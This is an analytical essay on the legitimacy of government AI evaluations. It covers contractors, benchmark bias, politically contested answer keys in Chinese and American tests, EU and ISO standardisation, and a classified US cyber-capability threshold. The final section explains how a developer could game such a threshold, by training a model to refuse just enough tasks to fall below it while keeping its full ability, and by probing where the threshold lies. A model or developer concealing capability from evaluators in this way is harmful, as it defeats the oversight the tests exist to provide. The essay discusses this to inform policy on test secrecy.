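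Value judgements can spread in the same way. If SecureBio gave attacks on crops a low priority, two governments' tests might neglect them without either government having debated it. Nothing suggests that SecureBio has made a bad choice of this kind, but neither government has an obvious reason to check the other's contract for one. One country's assumptions can also reach others without a shared contractor, because the United States exchanges evaluation methods with other governments through the International Network, as Just Security notes.

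Sharing authors makes results comparable, and both governments benefit when SecureBio fixes a bad item. There also may not be enough good virologists for two teams. The governments could keep the shared team and jointly pay a few outsiders to look only for what it has missed, which would take far less work than writing a second test.

### Language and culture

Some blind spots come from where the question writers live. Branford and Kraft cite an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which contained a disproportionate number of questions about men and Western places. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones. Most popular benchmarks for language models test only English, and those that cover less common languages often consist of translated or adapted English questions.

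Singapore's regulator recommends MMLU, which has one subject on what is clearly wrong by ordinary moral standards in the United States as of 2020. The questions helpfully specify whose standards apply, but a developer in Singapore who sees only the total score won't know that it partly reflects how well a model predicts American moral opinion.

Branford and Kraft argue that this is an injustice as well as bad sampling. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described five forms of oppression, and find four of them in benchmarking: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness and cultural imperialism. The last two are the most directly relevant to official tests. Powerlessness here means taking part in a practice without any authority over its terms, like a clinic that has to choose a chatbot by scores it can't question. Cultural imperialism means treating one group's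 point of view as everyone's. They call the injustice "avoidable" because well-funded laboratories could change the practice, even though nobody designed it to do harm.

"Oppression" may be too strong a word for what happens to a researcher whose benchmark gets few citations. The charge of powerlessness becomes more serious once a government adopts a test, because people can no longer ignore the test.

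Branford and Kraft want regulators to require local, recurring evaluations under democratic oversight. That makes sense for the contraception item, where answer keys for Denmark and Indonesia might reasonably differ. It makes less sense for virology, because a pathogen is equally dangerous in both countries, and separate tests would be expensive and hard to compare.

### When the answer key is political

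The hardest items to write are those on which governments themselves have a position. China and the United States both judge models' political answers, in three rather different ways:

| | China's question banks | American test of DeepSeek | American "unbiased AI" purchasing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what counts as a good answer | A national standards committee | The American testing centre | The president, in two general principles |
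| Who writes the questions | Companies that offer AI services | Authors whom NIST does not name | Mostly the companies that sell the models |
| Authority | Government regulation | The White House's AI Action Plan | An executive order |
| Consequence of a bad result | Trouble with a required security assessment | A published warning | Possible loss of a federal contract |

In China, the state openly decides which political answers are acceptable. The government's Interim Measures on generative AI provide for a security assessment. TC260, a standards committee, published the requirements for it in March 2024 as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The document covers more than 30 risks. Many of them, such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement, would be familiar anywhere, but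 others concern how to answer questions about China's political system and history. Two state agencies issued a national standard on the same subject, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect that November.

The committee leaves the questions to the companies. Each company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, according to a compliance guide by Tech Jacks Solutions, and a separate bank to test refusals. The version of the requirements that CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* applies to services for the public. The refusal bank includes questions that a model should answer as well as ones it should refuse, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything political. Companies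 have to guess what officials would accept when they write the questions. The rules have a clear legal basis and a published text, but Chinese citizens can't reject the answer key or vote out the people behind it.

Chinese researchers have put political material in ordinary benchmarks too. C-Eval, a multiple-choice test, has a section on "Ideological and Moral Cultivation", a compulsory university subject that includes Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) treats such items as checks on whether a model reflects the Party's view of reality. Some may be, but a model can correctly answer questions about a doctrine without endorsing it, just as it can predict American moral opinion without expressing the same views.

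In September 2025 the American testing centre marked models down for the opposite fault, repeating Chinese Communist Party narratives. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as American models did. The centre asked 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

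NIST says the centre built its private tests with academic institutions and other federal agencies, but does not name who wrote the questions. The State Department may have contributed. A Reuters story in The Standard, *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias, memo shows*, describes a memo about how State and Commerce officials put standard lists of questions to Chinese models in English and Chinese.

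The centre flagged particular talking points for each question. A model's score is the average percentage of these points that its answers align with, so an answer that repeats one of four flagged points scores 25 percent on that question. The scores behind the headline figure of "four times" are low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 scored 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models.

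If each of the 190 questions were scored yes or no, the gap of about 9 points in Chinese would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so it would probably not be due to chance. The gap of 2 or 3 points in English would have a margin of about 4 points and could be due to chance. The centre's finer scoring may give smaller margins. A later test with more questions found a similar pattern in Kimi K2 Thinking, which aligned with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English, according to NIST. Authors who tested only in English would have missed most of this pattern.

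Some of the talking points are false. If a model denies that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, it is wrong no matter who marks it or how widely the public was consulted. Other talking points are political positions. In the memo that Reuters saw, US officials treated support for China's claims to disputed islands in the South China Sea as alignment with Beijing. A company in Beijing may have to give the answer that those officials mark down. Several governments claim the islands, and test writers can't look up the correct owner.

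One way round this is to drop the answer key and compare models with each other. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from those of the comparison models in every category, but those from a copy of the same model hosted by Amazon did not. On 100 questions about American politics, neither version stood out. This supports the centre's general finding without relying on its key, although it also shows that the result depends on who runs the model. But the comparison models were mostly Western, and choosing them partly set the standard for judging the answers, as a key would. The results might have been different with mostly Asian models.

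Another way is to state the point of view openly. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study by the testing company Vals AI, counts a response as leaning towards China if, among other things, it describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". The results were mixed. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed the evidence. Readers who don't share the study's perspective can still use the results because Ozerov states it.

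The testing centre is in a more awkward position because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the DeepSeek report showed "American AI dominates". An author whose boss wants a particular country to win has a conflict of interest, as does an author who works for a developer.

So far, a bad score has led only to bad publicity, but a former State Department official writing in Just Security wants official testing standards to include "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". The results could then support legal restrictions on Chinese models. He argues, reasonably, that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary, but so would a ban based on the islands question. The evaluators would have to separate false statements from unwelcome opinions before anyone attached a penalty to the score.

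The American purchasing rules apply a political standard to American models as well. President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The biases to keep out include "diversity, equity, and inclusion," according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). The Department of Energy (2026) explained in a letter about its own purchases that agencies must enforce both principles.

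The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to check vendors' AI models for bias but did not write a test itself. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask for, at least, documents such as the usage policy and the developer's summary of the model, and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the vendor's own bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. For example, a vendor might have its model write one speech for a higher minimum wage and one against it, then compare the two. The vendor chooses the pairs and decides what counts as equal treatment. If the vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

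The two principles can also conflict. Suppose the evidence clearly favours one party's claim about the effects of a tax cut. A truthful model will treat the two parties' claims differently, and a test of paired prompts may record that as bias. The vendor, or whoever marks the test, has to decide which principle takes priority.

The General Services Administration (GSA) may take over some of the testing. Its first draft of a standard contract clause would have let the government run its own bias benchmarks at any time without disclosing its methods, and suspend or dismiss a contractor whose model failed, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that GSA's June 2026 revision tightened only the provisions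 on unbiased AI. GSA invited written comments until August and scheduled a public listening session, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. This consultation gives the clause more throughput legitimacy than most AI evaluations have.

It also has input legitimacy, because an elected president chose the principles. But politicians are parties to the dispute over what counts as political bias. This president regards diversity policies as ideology, and the next may say the same about opposition to them. OMB's memo lapses in December 2027 unless its director extends it, so it will at least come up for review.

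People who write political items need some distance from whoever won the last election, as well as a mandate from voters. For the same reason, several countries let independent commissions, rather than the governing party, draw electoral boundaries. A small commission with members from opposing parties could write bias tests and leave out any item whose answer its members couldn't agree on.

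## Standards organisations as authors of official tests

A commission that drops any item its members can't agree on would work rather like a standards committee. ISO, IEC and their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, have long written technical rules by getting national delegations to agree on a text. Governments now want them to write rules for AI in the same way, including methods for testing it. This process gives more people a say than hiring a contractor does, but it is slow, and the people with the strongest reason to attend are those whose products the rules will cover.

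### How a standard is made

A standard starts as a proposal, usually from one country's national standards body. The other national bodies on the relevant committee vote on whether to take it up. If they agree, a working group of experts writes a draft, the national bodies comment on it, and the experts revise it until enough national bodies vote to publish. At ISO and IEC, the committee SC 42 handles AI. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, counted 51 participating members and 26 observers on it in late 2025.

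Experts join the working groups through their national standards body. Anyone can apply to join a national body, as Gornet and Maxwell explain in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024), but the body charges a membership fee, which the expert's employer pays.

The staff time probably costs more than the fee. For *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) interviewed a small number of people who knew the European process. Most described prohibitive barriers for civil society groups, including the hours the work takes. A charity that sends someone one day a week for three years gives up about 140 days, well over half a working year. A company that sells AI can treat those days as a business expense because the standard will affect its products.

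EU law on standards gives four kinds of organisation a right to join European standards committees, and the European Commission funds one organisation of each kind to take part: about €1.37 million a year for consumers (ANEC), €1.65 million for small businesses (SBS), €833,000 for environmental groups (ECOS) and €366,000 for trade unions (ETUC). These grants cover standards on every subject, so only part of the money goes to AI.

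ISO and IEC offer no such right. Some of their committees, not necessarily the one on AI, have turned away ECOS, ETUC and SBS, according to an EU report that Hennessy and Mügge quote. This affects Europeans too, because about a third of CEN's publications come from ISO and nearly three-quarters of CENELEC's come from IEC. Of the 82 AI standards that SC 42 had published or begun by November 2025, about 20 overlapped with Europe's own plans for the AI Act.

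### How a voluntary text gains legal force

Standards are normally voluntary, but since 1985 the EU has written many of its product laws in general terms and relied on standards for the details. The AI Act does this for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in education, in managing workers or in deciding who gets essential services. The general-purpose models that the AI Office tests come under the Code of Practice instead.

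A standard gains legal force under the Act in four steps:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that lists the subjects to cover and sets a deadline. Its request for the AI Act has ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness.
2. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, drafts the text. National bodies hold a public consultation and vote. Since a 2022 amendment, only they can take decisions on standards that the Commission has requested. The Commission had complained that some multinationals held more votes in ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, than organisations representing everyone with an interest.
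3. The Commission checks whether the finished text matches the law and the request.
4. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

From then on, anyone who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. If a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has followed the cited standards, an inspector has to start by assuming that the software is legal, whereas a company that has used its own methods has to show that they are good enough. Some makers of biometric systems can also skip an outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards. Gornet and Maxwell therefore consider these standards voluntary in theory and close to compulsory in practice.

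The third step is a real check. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard, could satisfy the Act's rules on quality management. It decided that the standard couldn't, because the standard and the Act defined "risk" differently and their management systems had different overall aims.

### Who is on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21, according to Euronews (2025). Of these, 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55 percent. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, and 9 percent of members came from civil society.

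The European Commission cites a different count, from a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

The two counts may disagree because they classify consultants differently. If the questionnaire counted consultants as independents, companies would make up only 54 of the 143, or 38 percent, and everyone else 62 percent. Whether that classification is fair depends on who pays the consultants, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants them to name their clients. The counts may also cover different people. Hennessy and Mügge cite a figure of more than 1,000 experts for JTC 21 and its working groups, and those who answer a questionnaire about inclusiveness may not be typical of them.

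Headcounts are a poor measure of influence. SBS chairs the working group responsible for some of the most important standards for the Act, those on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS mostly follows the work. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists several other non-profits represented among the roughly 200 people registered for a meeting in Copenhagen that November, including the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

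Representatives of SaferAI attended as members of national delegations. SaferAI also works on the AI Office's contract for weapons risks, and Algorithm Audit, another active participant in JTC 21, works on the contract for sociotechnical risks. Opening a committee to civil society can therefore bring in some of the same experts who already write evaluations for the government, though this is not wrong in itself.

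### Whether a committee should settle questions of rights

In the EU's law on pleasure boats, legislators set a maximum noise level in decibels, and engineers only have to agree on how to measure it. But the AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", so someone other than the legislators has to decide what level is appropriate.

Fairness is harder still. Suppose the software for ranking job applicants shortlists 20 percent of the men and 15 percent of the women. A committee can specify how to calculate the ratio of the women's rate to the men's, which is 0.75 here. The software would fail the American rule of thumb that Asenion used in Singapore, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8, but would pass if the committee set the minimum at 0.7.

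Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, object that private bodies make such choices with little democratic control. The Act tells participants in standardisation to "seek" a balanced representation of interests but doesn't require them to achieve it. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the consumer group BEUC, calls for checking that each new law of this type doesn't delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. Gornet and Maxwell go further and argue that no technical standard can certify respect for fundamental rights, because whether a right has been violated depends on the circumstances and a court has to decide it.

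Galvagna raises almost the opposite worry, that JTC 21 will avoid the hard questions and write standards about procedures and paperwork. A company could then document its hiring software impeccably and still decide for itself how accurate or fair it should be. The two worries can't both come true for the same requirement, but either way a private committee or a company makes the political choice instead of parliament.

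The Commission's first argument for relying on standards bodies is that translating the law into technical specifications takes people who know how companies build AI, and companies will be the main users of those specifications. Standards bodies can also update a text more easily than legislators can amend a law. The committee works by consensus, so one company can't simply outvote everyone else.

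The Commission also monitors the drafting through seven observers registered with JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office's regulation unit. They have no vote and don't draft, but they tell the experts when a text departs from the Act. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. Their checklist requires that standards leave no room for arbitrary choices and that tests be reproducible. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to it, but the Commission decides what to do about the objection, so Berendt and colleagues are right that neither has a veto.

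These are good arguments for letting the committee decide how to measure accuracy, but weaker ones for letting it decide how much accuracy is enough. An official can reject a draft that contradicts the Act. But if the Act only says "appropriate", the official can judge the committee's number only against their own opinion. Closer supervision also carries a risk. Hennessy and Mügge warn that strong intervention by the EU could damage the integrity and legitimacy of the standards system the EU relies on.

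The Commission could set the contested numbers itself. Article 41 of the Act lets it issue "common specifications", its own technical rules, when standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. Galvagna also suggests that a public benchmarking institute could address questions that JTC 21 avoids. Either approach would leave measurement methods to the committee and make a public body answerable for the thresholds.

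### What the Court of Justice has decided

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled twice on the legal status of harmonised standards. In the first case, James Elliott Construction (C-613/14), an Irish builder sued its supplier of crushed stone after the stone damaged a building, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court agreed to do so in October 2016, because a harmonised standard has legal effects and therefore forms part of EU law. It also held that the Commission must monitor the drafting in detail and confirm that the final text complies.

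The ruling means judges can decide what a cited AI standard requires, so the committee's own interpretation isn't final. It doesn't make the standard compulsory, and it doesn't specify who must sit on the committee or what the committee must publish. It also leaves open whether the Court can strike a standard down. Berendt and colleagues cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who criticises the lack of court review of a standard's validity.

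The second case, Public.Resource.Org (C-588/21 P), was about access to standards, which standards bodies sell. Two non-profits had asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' copyright. In March 2024 the Court ruled that the public's interest in reading the law outweighed this concern. The Commission must now disclose cited standards on request. By March 2025 it had received about 350 requests for about 500 standards, according to a presentation to the Council of the EU.

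The Court left open whether copyright can apply to harmonised standards. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho points out that the Court also took no position on the agendas, minutes or lists of participants from their drafting. If JTC 21 wrote a cut-off of 0.7 into a fairness standard, anyone could read the number once the Commission had cited the standard, but they couldn't find out who had proposed it or why.

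The Commission reads the ruling narrowly, arguing that a draft has no legal effect before citation and that minutes never become law, so neither has to be public. It also told Corporate Europe Observatory that it held no minutes and no list of the experts' employers. A few of its officials can log in to the platform where JTC 21 keeps its documents, but for each expert it shows only the national body that appointed them. The committee's code of conduct also forbids participants who use information from outside the official minutes from revealing who else took part, unless those people consent.

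Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In November 2026 she found none, according to the summary in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026). She concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards properly and is working to involve civil society, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The decision supports the Commission's oversight, but the throughput legitimacy of JTC 21 remains in doubt as long as outsiders can't see how the committee reached its decisions.

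### ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI

Singapore wants an international standard for the kind of testing its Starter Kit recommends. The proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, covers systems that take text prompts and produce text. More than 35 national bodies were due to discuss it at an SC 42 meeting that Singapore hosted in April 2026. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the press release for the meeting, calls the proposed standard the first international standard of its kind.

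The formal status of the proposed ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 is modest. Voting on the proposal had closed by 10 June 2025, according to the Serbian standards body's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* (ISS, 2025). In mid-2026 ISO listed it as an approved work item at stage 20.00, on a scale where 60 means publication. ISO has registered it as a Technical Specification, a type of document for subjects that are still developing or on which members aren't ready to agree a full international standard. Part 2 of the series, a general overview of AI testing, came out as a Technical Specification in November 2025.

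*ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, which the British standards body BSI published, proposes a text that would define terms, describe how to assess a system by benchmarking and red teaming, and give guidance on interpreting and documenting the results. The text would cover only red teaming that works through prompts, which excludes attacks such as poisoning a model's training data. The proposal also rules out "specific quantitative technical details", such as a minimum number of prompts. Whoever runs the test would presumably still choose the items, the answer key and the passing score.

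Leaving the numbers out of a standard makes agreement easier, but customers then learn less from a company's claim to have followed it. Suppose two companies test chatbots that each give a dangerous answer to one prompt in 100. One company runs 100 prompts and the other runs 1,000. The first has a 37 percent chance of seeing no dangerous answers (0.99¹⁰⁰), while the second is almost certain to see some. Both could follow the same method and report very different results.

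The standard would still help if it required both companies to report how many prompts they ran, because a customer could then give less weight to the smaller test. It could also require them to report how they combine scores from several tests, since the method can change the result a great deal, as in Singapore's undesirable content cookbook.

MLCommons, the consortium of companies and academics behind AILuminate, is helping to write the standard. MLCommons says on its website that the standard has to answer what makes a benchmark useful, and that parts 2 and 3 of the series already cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. Few organisations know more about running benchmarks, but people may use the criteria it is helping to write to judge its own product. Singapore, which proposed the standard, already recommends AILuminate.

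Nothing suggests that MLCommons has skewed the draft in its own favour, and it can't publish the text without the votes of national bodies. A subtler risk is that people who have spent years on one kind of benchmark will sincerely regard its features as marks of quality, and that delegates who have never built one won't think to disagree. MLCommons itself says that "standards are made by those in the room", and it invites outsiders to contribute through its own working groups without going through ISO. This makes it easier to take part, but MLCommons decides which suggestions to pass on.

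Publication wouldn't give 42119-8 any legal force in Europe. CEN and CENELEC would first have to adopt a version of it in answer to a Commission request, and the Commission would have to cite it after the kind of check that ISO/IEC 42001 failed. A government could bind its suppliers to the standard sooner by writing it into their contracts.

### Europe's late standards

CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to deliver the standards for the AI Act. The Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the rules for high-risk systems were due to start. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from JTC 21, gives several reasons for the delay: the subject was new and complex, consensus took time, and many of the experts who had joined had never drafted a standard. Wider participation, which critics of the committee want more of, therefore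 contributed to the delay.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to have a small group finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They limited the group to experts who were already active, which gave newcomers and organisations that could attend only occasionally less chance of joining.

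The EU has also postponed the rules for some high-risk systems until December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

In February 2026 the Commission had not cited any standard under the Act. On 19 October it announced a reference in the Official Journal to EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard for quality management in high-risk AI systems (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). It had previously rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the same subject. Quality management is about how a company organises its work, so following the new standard doesn't show that the company's hiring software is accurate enough or treats women fairly.

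## Tests kept secret from the public

Anyone can ask the European Commission for a copy of EN 18286 and read what it requires of a company. In the United States, a developer can't look up what makes its model a "covered frontier model", because both the test and the threshold are classified. The White House also hasn't published its rules for handling a model that qualifies.

### What the executive order says

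President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The main worry behind it was that the newest models could find flaws in widely used software faster than anyone could fix them, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Anthropic had discovered this ability in its Claude Mythos model and delayed the public release while 150 organisations used a preview to look for flaws to fix.

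The order gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also "determine the threshold" at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The White House text says that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", who must consult several other officials. "Such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, applying it to each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both.

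The three agencies must also design a "voluntary framework" with developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still in development would qualify, and to give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days before they plan to release" the model to "other trusted partners". These partners are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early to strengthen their defences. The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Some news reports instead count the 30 days back from the public launch.

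An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. His AI adviser, David Sacks, defended the shorter period, saying developers could take part "without delaying new model releases".

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that on 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and had no plans to show it to anyone else.

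The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that even if things are unclassified, that doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". But developers need to read the framework to decide whether to take part. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies that officials hadn't briefed would have to decide without seeing the terms.

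The public knows about the framework only through leaks. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on the meetings describe a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean that developers may have to restrict their own staff's use of the model for up to 30 days.

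The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This spares their developers some trouble, but Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that concern Washington most.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026). Two weeks earlier, the NSA's deputy director had declined to name the companies taking part, though he wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026).

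### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued four federal bodies on 1 September to enforce the request. Its complaint calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. In mid-September it narrowed the request to four things:

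- the text of the framework
- the terms for companies that join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for information on software flaws
- the names of the trusted partners
- the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse

The list doesn't include the benchmark or the threshold, so even a complete victory might not reveal how the government tests models.

On 30 October the government refused to release anything, despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and described each one in an index. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index:

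| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal deliberations or privilege |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations or privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model | 46 | National security, the cybersecurity law, and commercial confidentiality |

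The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also says the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists, which is a believable reason to withhold their names.

The case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, yet in August the White House official defended keeping the framework private as though it were unclassified. Perhaps someone had classified part of it, or the official was being imprecise. Protecting internal deliberations also makes more sense for a draft order than for a finished document that officials had already reviewed with outside companies.

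In the index, the messages about trusted partners start on 25 June, so officials were approving early access to a covered model five weeks before they finished the framework. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

### Whether the label is voluntary

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, summed up the order in a post quoted by Breaking Defense: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order's text supports him, because a developer can refuse to hand over its model, but the order doesn't require the developer's consent before the NSA's director designates it.

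The NSA can't easily test an unreleased model unless the developer shares it. It can test a released model as any customer could, but by then it has missed the chance to do so before the public gets access. The developer may not find out about the label, because the order tells officials to share their assessments only "as appropriate".

A label could still matter a great deal, because the government has other powers. The order rules out mandatory licensing only under the section that creates the framework, and it does not change any agency's existing legal authority. Forlini recounts that the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that same June, which effectively took them off the market until the company improved their security. A developer thinking of refusing a request for access will probably remember this.

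Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank, told Fortune that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime". That may go too far, since official licensing would block every unapproved model and this framework does not. But how voluntary the framework is depends on what happens to developers that refuse, and outsiders can't find that out while the list of participants is secret.

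### Whether the testing centre stopped publishing

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the American testing centre, now CAISSI, to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. One of the officials behind the instruction was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office later refused Protect Democracy's request. A White House spokeswoman responded only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

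In November the Associated Press reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", in a story carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). That isn't literally true. CAISI (2026) assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, and NIST's list of the centre's output shows later reports on two more Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The centre has also kept publishing guidance on methods, most recently NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI.)

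The list shows no report since June on a new American model. But the public may have lost less than the headlines suggest. Most of the models the centre had reported on since it was renamed in 2025 were Chinese, and the Congressional Research Service notes that its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic never provided for public transparency.

The centre has also reportedly stopped publishing findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department about the reports in August. Trump's AI Action Plan had told the centre to publish such results "as appropriate".

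Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) had already asked the White House to let the civilian centre publish its findings "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's role in testing models, but argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

The centre is not in a strong position to insist. It has no permanent director, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House will soften the findings, while others hope the closer relationship will bring more money.

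### What has to be secret

An agency can hide a test's items, its method, its threshold or its results. Each argument for secrecy justifies hiding only some of these:

| Reason for secrecy | Items and answer key | Method | Threshold | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers could train on the items | Hide until retired | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| The items contain usable attacks | Hide while dangerous | Publish an outline | Publish | Publish total scores |
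| Developers could tune a model to score just below the threshold | Hide | Publish | Hide | Hide exact scores |
| Enemies could learn what the government can't detect | Hide | Hide details of coverage | Publish | Publish total scores |

Test items can justifiably be kept secret to prevent contamination, which occurs when a model is trained on the items it will be tested on. The European Commission does this with its contractors' new tests. But knowing that a test has 300 items and gives each model ten attempts doesn't let a developer train on those items, so preventing contamination is not a reason to withhold such details.

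Dangerous content is a stronger reason to keep test items secret, but it is not a reason to hide which subjects they cover. If an item requires a model to break into a hospital's appointment system through an unfixed flaw, publishing the item and its answer would give criminals a working attack.

Whether to publish the threshold is a harder question. Suppose it is 60 and a developer's model scores 64. If the developer knows the threshold, it can train the model to refuse a few more hacking tasks and score 59, even though a user who gets past the refusals can still use the model's full hacking ability. Keeping the threshold secret makes this more difficult.

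But the order lets developers ask whether a model they are still building would qualify. A developer that can estimate its own models' scores could ask about several versions, and each answer could halve the range in which the threshold might lie. Five such answers would narrow it from 100 points to about three. Officials may also tell developers the threshold, according to Axios. So the companies with a reason to game the threshold may learn it, while academics and journalists, who have no model to disguise, do not. A developer that wants to avoid an early review can also decline one, which is much easier than retraining a model.

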